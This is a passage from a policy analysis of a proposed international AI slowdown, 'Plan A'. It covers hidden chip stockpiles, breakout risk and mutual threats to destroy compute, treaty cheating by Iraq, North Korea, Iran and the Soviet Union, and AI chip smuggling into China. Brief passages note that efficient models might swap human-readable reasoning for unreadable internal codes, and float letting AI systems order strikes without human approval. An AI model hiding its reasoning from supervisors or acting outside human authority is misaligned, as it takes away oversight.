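The delay also depends on nobody finding a radically more efficient way to build AI. Some critics point to the human brain, which by some estimates learns with far less computation than today's largest training runs. A defender of the model argued that sudden advances needing only a small fraction of frontier compute have been rare, and that Plan A gives no reason to expect more of them. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but a government relying on the plan would need the forecast to hold for ten years.

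### How far to trust the estimates

The size of the hoard affects the delay even more than wear does. Under the same rule, three times as many hidden chips would cut the delay from 11 years to five. The team's range for the diverted compute runs from 0.1% to 1.4%, and the delay would vary by a factor of about six across that range. "More than a decade" therefore applies to only part of the range, and a government that missed 1% of the world's chips might have much less time than one that missed 0.25%.

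The estimates also assume that inspectors do their job well. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the story deliberately makes America wise, while other countries behave as they naturally would. The 98.5% figure is therefore closer to what a very capable government could achieve than to what a typical one would. The modeling team doesn't claim certainty about it. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and the team has asked for more research on them.

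The forecasts of chip numbers don't provide an independent check either, because Romeo Dean made the forecast for AI 2027 and, according to Timewell, also led the compute modelling for Plan A. The model is most useful for showing which unknowns matter, such as how many chips go missing, how much compute speeds up research and how long chips last. It can't reliably estimate the probability that a real state would cheat successfully.

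The scenario nevertheless puts the chance that a secret project stays hidden and progresses fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. That conclusion also depends on the stakes. At a 10% chance of success, cheating is worthwhile on average if the gain from winning is more than nine times the loss from failing. A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant might accept those odds, unless the punishment for getting caught was severe.

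A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection, that China might sign the deal and cheat even if it expected the secret project to fail, because the deal would still slow America down. But China would get that benefit just by signing, and a secret project would put the benefit at risk because its discovery could end the deal. Slowing America down is therefore a better reason to sign in bad faith than to hide chips.

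### Where hidden chips matter more

The two plans would affect the value of a hoard very differently. Forethought calculates from the scenario's growth rates that the world's compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By then, a stock of 500,000 hidden H100e would have shrunk from 0.25% of world compute to about one part in four million, even if every chip still worked. Law-abiding countries would also have legal AI as capable as the best human experts, so a slightly weaker secret model would give the cheater little advantage.

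Online discussion of the plan compared this with a stricter proposal, in which governments would stop AI development and dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips. One commenter, apparently a member of the Plan A team, argued that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a lot in the stricter world. The commenter imagined that in 2040 governments still cannot agree on how to restart AI, while the secret project has improved its methods 10- or 100-fold and is a few years from automating AI research.

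This is at least possible. If 9% of the 100,000 GPUs failed each year, 39,000 would remain after ten years. With methods 10 to 100 times more efficient, they could do the work of 390,000 to 3.9 million GPUs using the original methods. The writer still didn't think it was obvious which of the two worlds would be safer.

The supporter of dismantling thought the danger was exaggerated. He doubted that the United States or China would start such a project after both had been frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries, and he couldn't see who else would have 100,000 GPUs to hide. He put the chance that spies would discover the project at over 70%, and thought other countries would probably then bomb it. He also argued that even a very capable AI would need factories, robots and drones before it could defeat other countries, and that these would be hard to miss in a world that otherwise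 had no advanced chips or robots.

By the same reasoning, he thought Plan A might be the more dangerous of the two, because huge data centres, a robot economy and an army of drones would already exist under it. A secret AI could help its owner seize and use a few percent of the legal chips. In his view, the hidden chips only have to be good enough to produce a better AI than anyone else's, because the legal economy would supply the other resources.

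His argument about visible industry is strongest for a state that wants to conquer others, and weaker for one that wants to carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen, because neither requires a robot economy. He also assumes that fear of AI would stop both governments from cheating. Another commenter replied that even if both were frightened, either could still gain power by building an AI slightly stronger than the agreement allowed. The supporter of dismantling answered that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating.

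Scher and colleagues propose a less drastic approach than dismantling, in which people could keep using today's AI models on monitored chips and factories could keep producing chips under inspection. The coalition's members couldn't lawfully use those chips to train a better model. If a secret project came close to success, they would therefore have no comparable AI to counter it and would have to stop it. MIRI's author expects governments that take the danger seriously to go as far as destroying another country's AI infrastructure if sanctions and diplomacy fail.

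A long halt could also become harder to enforce as AI needs less hardware, even if nobody hides chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI that needs an enormous data centre today might eventually run on a university department's hardware. Inspectors would then have to find a few scattered machines instead of a warehouse. The same page expresses doubt that an agreement would last 50 years without achieving anything, which is one reason Plan A keeps moving forward.

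### The "dry tinder" in legal data centres

Forethought's main criticism of Plan A is that the declared chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down, even though the extra compute could help make AI safer. It compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds large structures of dry wood to study the fire.

If ten times the compute gives five times the speed, an intelligence explosion in 2033, with 100 times as much compute as in 2030, would be 25 times as fast. In 2040, with 10,000 times as much, it would be about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These estimates come from applying the rule far beyond any experience, so the 2040 figures in particular could be badly wrong. Some steps, such as long experiments, might not speed up at all.

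Published research adds to the danger because everyone can read about the new methods, including those an international body has judged too dangerous to use. A government that broke the treaty could apply all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would become able to attempt this through the 2030s as they acquired enough compute.

A hoard would be almost irrelevant in such a breakout. A tenth of the declared chips in 2029, if connected efficiently, could finish in a day and a half the run that would take 500,000 hidden H100s two months. Each government would also know that its rivals could do the same, which would give it a reason to go first.

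How serious the objection is depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought reasons that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create a much greater danger than it removed. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan as a whole.

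The Plan A team knew about the problem, which the critic had raised on a draft. Someone replying in the online discussion defended the growth in compute as a deliberate choice, arguing that a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips, so legal progress that comes mainly from more chips helps a hoarder less. Plan A makes a hoard less valuable but creates a larger legal stock that someone could seize. The team seems to consider seizure more likely than successful hiding. One defender of the model gave a secret project about a 10% chance of matching the best human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

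### Threatening to destroy the compute

Plan A's main protection against a breakout is a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted messages. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. A government that detected cheating could cut off the messages and destroy the other side's data centres.

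A threat to destroy a cheater's data centres may fail if an intelligence explosion takes only days. If a government needs several days to detect the cheating or destroy the data centres, the cheater might already have copied the new model and its methods to another site. Prevention becomes more complicated when a third power catches up. For example, if the United States could strike only some of Europe's data centres and China could strike only the others, neither country could stop a European breakout alone.

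Forethought is most worried that the victim would decide not to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a government refrains from attacking because the other side would strike back. Under Plan A, fear of retaliation would discourage the victim of cheating from punishing the cheater. If America cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the physical economy. A president or party leader might hesitate for a few days, and the delay could be fatal. One suggested remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval, which would create obvious dangers.

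China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In the scenario, countries keep some chips in storage, safe from the threat, in the same proportions as before the deal, which Forethought puts at 80% for the United States and 8% for China. In 2040 China would own more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed each other's data centres.

The destruction would also restore the value of old hidden chips. Suppose that only the stored chips survived, and that they equalled the world's total at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100e. A secret stock of 500,000 H100e, which growth had reduced to one part in four million of the world's total, would again be about 0.25% of it, minus any chips that had worn out. If the chip factories had also been destroyed, nobody could quickly make the hoard obsolete again. A state that expected the deal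 to end violently would therefore have a reason to keep hidden chips that looked worthless while the deal lasted.

### Freezing chips and improving methods

Forethought leans towards the opposite way of slowing AI down, in which governments would stop building chip factories and data centres but let AI improve gradually through better methods. A breakdown of the deal would then do less damage, because the stock of chips would not have been growing. Governments could also add compute later if they changed their minds, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built.

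The disadvantage is that better methods are likely to leak to secret projects. A hoarder's share of the world's compute would then stop collapsing, and each of his chips would become more useful. Legal AI might also be harder to supervise. Larger models can reason in written steps that people can read, but more efficient ones might replace these with unreadable internal codes.

The critique suggests limiting the leaks through measures such as better information security and favoring methods that work only with very large amounts of compute. It also proposes designing legal chips and software for each other, so that the newest methods would run very inefficiently on a secret project's hardware. This would make hidden chips become obsolete again without enlarging the world's stock of chips. The hoarder's chips would still work, but he would have to adapt every stolen method to hardware that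 the method's designers had deliberately not supported.

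## What Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the Soviet Union chose to keep

Several states have broken weapons treaties, and inspectors, defectors and captured documents later revealed much of what they hid. If the argument about chips is sound, cheaters should stockpile what lasts and keep the means to make more of what spoils. The cases of Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the Soviet Union offer a rough test, because these states worked with both materials that last for thousands of years and agents that can spoil within a year.

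### Iraq's plan to turn reactor fuel into a bomb

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. About two weeks later, its leaders ordered scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel and build a nuclear bomb within six months, according to Albright (1997) in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, and the IAEA was inspecting it. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, cites an IAEA estimate that Iraq could have recovered around 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

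Iraq turned to the imported fuel, which had lost none of its value in storage, because it had nothing else ready. It had spent more than $1 billion on at least five ways of enriching uranium, but its first production plant was at least a year behind schedule and the main enrichment programme had produced almost no highly enriched uranium.

The crash plan fell behind too, and according to Albright it was several months late by mid-January 1991, when allied bombing stopped it. FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA findings, reports that Iraq might have had enough uranium for one low-yield device by the end of 1991, but its scientists did not expect to assemble the device before the end of 1992. The six-month plan would therefore have taken more than two years. Iraq already had the material that usually takes longest to get, but it still had to process the uranium and finish designing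 the bomb.

The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) uses the timing of the missile programme to assess whether Iraq had always meant to take the fuel. Under a plan from 1988, Iraq wanted its first bomb in 1991, but the missile designed to carry it wouldn't be ready until 1993. If Iraq had long intended to make a bomb from the fuel by 1991, it should have started on a substitute missile well before August 1990, but it apparently started only in August or September. These dates fit a plan that Iraq improvised after the invasion, separately from its long-term programme.

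The fuel was a declared civilian stock that happened to last, and Iraq tried to seize it when war looked likely. Iraq probably didn't buy it in order to cheat later. None of these accounts gives the uranium's long life as a reason for the plan.

Inspectors knew about the fuel but not what Iraq intended to do with it. The press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information. Iraq kept the crash plan secret for five years, and it came to light only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Likewise, an accurate count of declared AI chips would not reveal a plan to seize them.

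### Iraq's problem with shelf life

The best evidence that shelf life influenced a government comes from Iraq's chemical programme before the 1991 war. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that the short shelf life of Iraq's nerve agents hadn't mattered during the war with Iran, when the army used them as fast as the factories made them (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). After that war ended in August 1988, Iraq wanted chemical weapons as a deterrent, so it needed to store some.

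Iraq stopped producing chemical weapons agents and worked on making them purer and longer-lasting. Meanwhile, its chemical weapons complex produced shampoo, disinfectants and simple pesticides. Saddam threatened his enemies with chemical weapons in a speech on 2 April 1990, and within a month the production lines were running again. By August Iraq had deployed about 1,000 chemical bombs and 50 missile warheads.

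This is close to what the argument implies for something that spoils. Iraq relied on its factories partly because the agents had a short shelf life. But according to the report, it also had no immediate need for them in 1989, so it might have stopped production even if they had kept well.

### What Iraq destroyed in 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to disarm before it could export oil freely again. Iraq's leaders expected the inspections to be ineffective and short, so they hid weapons, chemical ingredients and equipment, but the plan lasted less than three months.

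In late June an IAEA team led by David Kay tried to enter two sites. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the team left with photographs and video of undeclared equipment for enriching uranium. Mahmud Bilal, an Iraqi scientist, told the Special Advisor to the DCI that officials who feared another war with the United States then ordered him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological weapons within 48 hours. When Bilal said this was impossible, they told him to use the air force and the missile force. Iraq destroyed most of the weapons in July and finished the chemical stockpile by the end of the year. Ten tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas were forgotten in the rush, and Iraq destroyed them a month later.

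Iraq seems to have destroyed nearly everything. If it had decided what to keep based on shelf life, it would have destroyed its nerve agents, many of which had probably spoiled, and kept its mustard agent, which can last more than a decade in artillery shells. The Iraq Survey Group's key findings, in *Regime Strategic Intent*, include no evidence that Iraq kept any of its banned Scud-type missiles after 1991, although missiles last for decades with maintenance.

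The 550 missing mustard shells that later worried UNMOVIC might be an exception. A former minister, Huwaysh, told the Special Advisor to the DCI that Iraq had kept all of them for future use and still had them in early 2003. Most other officials said the shells had burned by accident near Karbala. The investigators couldn't determine which account was true. If Huwaysh was right, Iraq kept some of its longest-lasting chemical weapons, but only a tiny number compared with the 54,000 chemical shells it said it had fired at Iran.

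### What Iraq kept, and how it decayed

Iraq kept papers, people and equipment that also had civilian uses. Immediately after Kamel's defection, it gave inspectors more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, according to Albright. The IAEA reported that Iraq handed over 9 kilometres of microfilm the following year.

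Iraq's biological programme fits the predicted pattern best. *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. But until 1994 it greatly expanded Al Hakam, a plant that had made agents for the weapons and that Iraq now claimed was producing civilian goods. The plant survived until 1996, when the UN supervised its destruction. Iraq's missile engineers had even better cover because the UN allowed missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so they could legally continue their work and keep most of their factories.

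Iraq had a good reason, unrelated to shelf life, for these choices. A shell full of nerve agent proves a violation, while a chemist or a fermentation tank may be doing innocent work. According to the Survey Group, Saddam wanted above all to get sanctions lifted and intended to rebuild his weapons afterwards. Starting a banned programme too soon would have put sanctions relief at risk.

The abilities Iraq tried to preserve also declined. It moved nuclear scientists into related jobs, forbade them to leave the country and later gave them large pay rises. Yet the Survey Group found that Iraq's ability to restart the nuclear programme "progressively decayed" after 1991. Under sanctions, spare parts became scarce and staff could no longer train abroad. By 2003, Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. A former specialist said nerve agents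 would take up to two years, provided Iraq could import the ingredients.

So production capacity isn't a permanent substitute for a stockpile. A state that hoped to resume making AI chips after a long ban would have to keep its engineers working in the meantime, which would be easier under an agreement that allowed some chipmaking than under one that shut the industry down.

The evidence about Saddam's intentions is weaker than the evidence about the weapons. He left no written plan for reviving the programmes, and many of the officials who described his wishes expected to face trial. The account of the destruction also depends heavily on Bilal. Investigators fully examined less than 0.25 per cent of Iraq's more than 10,000 weapons caches, though they concentrated on the likeliest sites.

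### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea hid plutonium, a material that would last, and benefited from doing so. In May 1992 it told the IAEA it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors who sampled the site found signs of at least three operations between 1989 and 1991.

Inspectors could date North Korea's secret work because plutonium decays at a predictable rate, though this decay barely reduces its usefulness in a bomb. Americium builds up again after each chemical separation, so the amount present shows roughly when the last separation took place. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

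Inspectors never established how much plutonium was missing. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the best evidence of how much it had made. About four years later, member states at the IAEA's General Conference were still urging North Korea to preserve information that could verify its first report, according to the Acronym Institute. American intelligence agencies judged that the country might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

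Even such a small amount gave other governments a reason for caution, because a state's first bomb changes an opponent's calculations far more than its twentieth. Between 1989 and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, about 0.05% of any hidden plutonium-239 would have decayed. Over the same 17 years, a hidden stock of chips that lost 9% a year would have shrunk to a fifth, and the remaining chips would have been many generations behind new ones.

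North Korea probably got more bomb material from fuel rods that inspectors had been watching than from its hidden plutonium. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactor and left about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage under inspection. When the agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and extracted enough plutonium from the rods for several more bombs. After eight years in storage, the plutonium was still just as usable in weapons. Nobody outside North Korea knows which plutonium it used in the 2006 test.

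North Korea had also been working on uranium enrichment, with help from the Pakistani centrifuge specialist A. Q. Khan. This gave it a second source of bomb material while inspectors were watching the first. In 2002, American officials accused it of having a secret enrichment programme, but outsiders saw a working plant only in 2010, when North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists and said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges.

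No published North Korean document gives plutonium's long life as a motive. North Korea had a reactor that produced plutonium, so it may have kept plutonium because that was what it could make. The freeze on plutonium production is also enough to explain the country's interest in uranium.

### Iran's uranium and how breakout time works

Iran hid enrichment plants, but it built up most of its enriched uranium in the open. An exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed another at Fordow in 2009. The IAEA was cautious in its first reports on the hidden work. According to the Acronym Institute, the agency's director general noted in 2003 that Iran was cooperating more, but that it sometimes gave information slowly and in pieces, and that some of this information contradicted its earlier statements.

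A 2015 deal limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium in the form of a gas compound. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limit the next year. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The agency counts about 42 kg of this material as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

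Analysts calculate nuclear breakout time from the enrichment work required, which they measure in separative work units. If *W* is the work remaining and *C* is the work the available centrifuges can do in a year, enrichment takes *W*/*C* years. The state also needs time to rearrange its equipment, and making a weapon takes longer still.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 4,800 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, but only about 60 units from uranium already enriched to 60%. The next table gives the enrichment time for two hypothetical plants, excluding all preparation.

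| Starting material | Work needed | Plant that does 5,000 units a year | Plant that does 500 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 4,800 units | Almost a year | Almost ten years |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | About 60 units | Four or five days | About six weeks |

A stock of enriched uranium stores the work centrifuges have already done, and that work doesn't decay. If an attack destroyed nine tenths of the larger plant but missed the stock, Iran or any other state could still enrich a bomb's worth in about six weeks, compared with almost ten years if it had lost the stock too.

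The nearest AI equivalent to enriched uranium is a partly trained model, which stores the results of past calculations. But rivals can later use better methods to get the same results with far less compute, while a centrifuge operator has no comparable way to catch up.

After Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025, the whereabouts of the 60% uranium mattered more than the number of surviving centrifuges. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November 2025 the agency reported that it still couldn't verify the stock. It had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer trace the material from its last measurement. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, thought most of the uranium was still at the damaged sites, but the agency had no measurement to confirm this. The 441 kg figure is therefore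 an estimate of what Iran had when the bombing began.

Other steps towards a bomb may have become harder. The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* describes a study by Albright's research institute. Before the June 2025 strikes, intelligence assessments reportedly held that Iran could probably build a weapon in less than six months. The institute now rates Iran's chances of building one as low even over one or two years, mainly because it lost equipment and specialists as well as buildings. The claim is disputed, since earlier American intelligence assessments reportedly found no significant delay. If the institute is right, Iran still has the lasting part of its programme but has lost much of what it needs to use it.

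Iran also kept its nuclear weapons documents. In 2018, some 15 years after its organised weapons programme is thought to have ended, Israeli agents stole a large archive of them from a warehouse in Tehran.

Iran may not have chosen the archive and the uranium for their durability. It increased its enrichment step by step after the United States left the nuclear deal, which suggests that it wanted bargaining power, and it says that its programme is peaceful. Whatever the motive, each step added to a lasting stock of enriched uranium and left less work for a later breakout.

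### The Soviet Union's standby plants

The Soviet Union came closest to running a large secret programme for perishable weapons. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. It then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

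Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that the Soviet military kept stocks of agents and replaced them as they lost strength. He also said that several large plants, including one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, were meant to start full production when Moscow ordered them to prepare for war.

With plants on standby, the military needed only enough stock to last until the plants reached full output. As an invented example, suppose an army would use 10 units of an agent a month during a two-year war, the agent spoils after a year, and the plants need three months to reach full output. Having the plants would cut the stock the army must store and replace every year from 240 units to 30. This is why a state might combine a small fresh stock with a large idle production capacity.

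Few states could do the same with AI chips, because most lack advanced chip factories. A state that had to import its chips would need a secret supply network instead.

Replacing the stock helped expose the Soviet programme. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this believable. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. A sealed store of finished weapons would have needed fewer workers and carried no risk of a production accident, though someone could still have revealed it.

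Shelf life was at least part of the reason for this system, if Alibek is right that the military replaced agents as they weakened. But it can't fully explain the standby plants, which were normal in the Soviet economy. Soviet planners also kept spare wartime capacity for tanks and ammunition, which last much longer. The standby plants also looked less incriminating than warehouses of weapons.

Soviet officials sometimes gave up a stock before it had spoiled. In 1988, as foreign inspections became more likely, they buried a large quantity of anthrax on an island in the Aral Sea. American tests there about a decade later found that some of the spores were still alive. Like Iraq's leaders in 1991, the officials apparently cared more about what inspectors might find than about how long the stock would last.

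Much of this history depends on the memories of people who left. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so no outsider has been able to check how large the stocks were or how often the military replaced them.

### Whether shelf life explains what states kept

The next table compares the four countries, with Iraq's nuclear and chemical programmes listed separately because they dealt with very different materials.

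| Programme | What the state hid | How long it stayed useful | What exposed it | Evidence that lifetime was a motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Enrichment work, documents and the 1990 crash plan | Uranium indefinitely; skills declined over the 1990s | Inspections after the war and a defector | None |
| Iraq, chemical | Weapons until 1991, then documents and equipment | Some nerve agents under a year; mustard more than 12 years | Inspections and a defector | Yes for planning in 1988–90, but not for the destruction in 1991 |
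| North Korea | Plutonium, then uranium enrichment | Plutonium indefinitely | Laboratory samples, satellites and intelligence | None |
| Iran | Enrichment plants and weapons documents | Uranium indefinitely | Exiles and foreign intelligence | None |
| Soviet Union, biological | Agents and standby plants | Agents needed replacing | An accident and defectors | Some, mainly from Alibek |

The four cases roughly match the prediction. North Korea and Iran accumulated materials that last, while Iraq and the Soviet Union relied on factories for agents that spoil. But there is direct evidence only from Iraq and the Soviet Union that officials considered how long their weapons would last. This may be because people who store plutonium have little reason to discuss whether it will keep.

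Inspection pressure explains Iraq's behaviour after April 1991 much better than shelf life does. Iraq destroyed durable and perishable weapons together and kept whatever looked innocent. Cost also mattered, because Iraq lacked money for new weapons in the early 1990s. Its chemical industry recovered only after the UN allowed Iraq to sell oil for food and Iraq began diverting some of the proceeds.

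The materials that most shortened a breakout were often ones inspectors already knew about. Iraq planned to use declared reactor fuel, North Korea later used fuel rods that inspectors had been watching, and Iran reported its growing stock of enriched uranium to the IAEA. An AI agreement might face a similar problem with declared chips. However, the nuclear materials could stay usable for decades until a government decided to break out, while a stock of declared chips would stay useful that long only if its owners kept replacing the chips.

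### What four known cheaters cannot reveal

Four cases are too few for firm conclusions, and these are not a random sample. They are well known because someone exposed them. A state that hid a few kilograms of plutonium in 1985 and never touched it again would not appear in any history of treaty cheating.

Uneven detection can distort the comparison between hoarding and production. Suppose 20 states hide a finished stock and 20 keep a secret factory running, and investigators discover 10% of the stocks and half of the factories. Historians would then know of two hoarders and ten producers, and might conclude that cheaters strongly prefer production, even though the two groups are the same size. The real record is likely biased in this direction, because factories employ more people and cause more accidents than stocks do.

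Records of successful detection have the same problem. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems in wide use had no known major failures, but they had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system with a 70% chance of catching each cheater would catch three out of three about a third of the time, so a perfect record against three is weak evidence that it would catch a fourth.

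Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of believing in a stockpile that no longer exists. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They were wrong about both. Iraq had lied for years and had destroyed its weapons without witnesses, so it couldn't prove they were gone.

Chips could cause the same confusion, because a data centre that discards broken chips leaves the same gap in the records as one that hides working chips. An agreement could reduce the problem by requiring owners to keep every broken chip until an inspector has counted it.

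## What chip smuggling shows about continuous covert supply

Buyers in China have been evading American export controls on AI chips for several years. This smuggling is the closest observed example of the continuous secret buying that a treaty cheater would need to keep a hidden stock of chips up to date.

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By mid-2024, members of eight smuggling networks had each shown journalists evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

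This trade differs from treaty cheating in several ways. Many buyers are companies or universities, and Chinese law doesn't stop local vendors from selling the chips, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026). C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found government records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Buyers could also get some advanced chips legally, and no inspector was looking for the smuggled ones at their destination.

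Supplying a treaty cheater would probably be harder than smuggling chips is today, because the cheater would have to hide the chips from inspectors and could hardly buy them on an open market. But a cheating government might need far fewer chips than China's technology industry, and it could give its suppliers money and protection that an ordinary criminal network lacks.

### How many chips reached China

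The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). The researchers simulated two kinds of smuggling network, one handling small orders and the other large ones, and used figures from reported cases where they could. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, but the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

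Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI got 530,000 from the export side by adding up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounting doubtful claims and allowing for undetected cases. It got 700,000 from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one sold.

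These two results are less independent than they look. Epoch AI took part of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, and some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both sides. Epoch AI also compares its result with an estimate of 452,000 H100e by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, but the analyst started from CNAS's figure for 2024. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers or the size of their orders, the error could affect all three estimates.

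Customs records provide a check that doesn't rely on interviews with sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Some of the gap could be innocent, since two countries may record the same goods differently when they pass through a third.

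Even the low estimates are large enough to matter for a treaty. In the earlier example of steady buying, the cheater bought about 39,000 H100e in the first year and doubled his purchases annually. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100e, enough to cover his purchases until well into the fourth year.

The same estimates put the flow in 2024 at 159,000 H100e, so it tripled in a year, growing roughly as fast as the world's total compute. Epoch AI attributes some of the increase to changes in the export rules that made smuggling more attractive, and it thinks recent arrests may since have reduced the flow. Growth in legal sales also helps smugglers. CNAS (2023) predicted that opportunities to divert restricted chips would increase as companies sold more of them around the world. An agreement that froze production would take away that advantage.

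### How long the networks ran

The largest prosecution concerns servers from an American manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants tried to hide the scheme from a company audit and a government inspection. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the scheme began around October 2023, and one of the three defendants has pleaded guilty. Super Micro isn't a defendant.

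In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner also pleaded guilty. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they and others exported or tried to export. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case as having reached China. At $25,000 each, the price implied by some of Epoch AI's other cases, those chips would be worth about $44 million, so much of the $160 million worth may never have reached China.

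Smaller networks lasted at least as long. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that ALX Solutions allegedly exported chips for almost three years. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (2025) describes an operation that allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the owner of Earthmade Computer allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers.

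| Case | Alleged period of activity | Length | Charges or guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | 33 months | August 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | October 2023 to at least May 2025 | At least 19 months | March 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | From 2023 | Unclear | November 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 to 2024 | Up to two years | October 2026 |
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | About 7 months | October 2025 |

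Investigators can become suspicious long before anyone is charged. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in 2024. Nvidia kept selling to it until June 2025. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs and that Nvidia could find the equivalent of about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. US authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed when they disclosed their criminal investigation, and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has maintained that he didn't believe the company had diverted chips.

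### Whether repeated buying leads to exposure

Repeated purchases left evidence. Investigators found at least 20 suspicious shipments in ALX Solutions' records, along with payments from companies in Hong Kong and China. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier transactions, so one mistake can expose years of trade.

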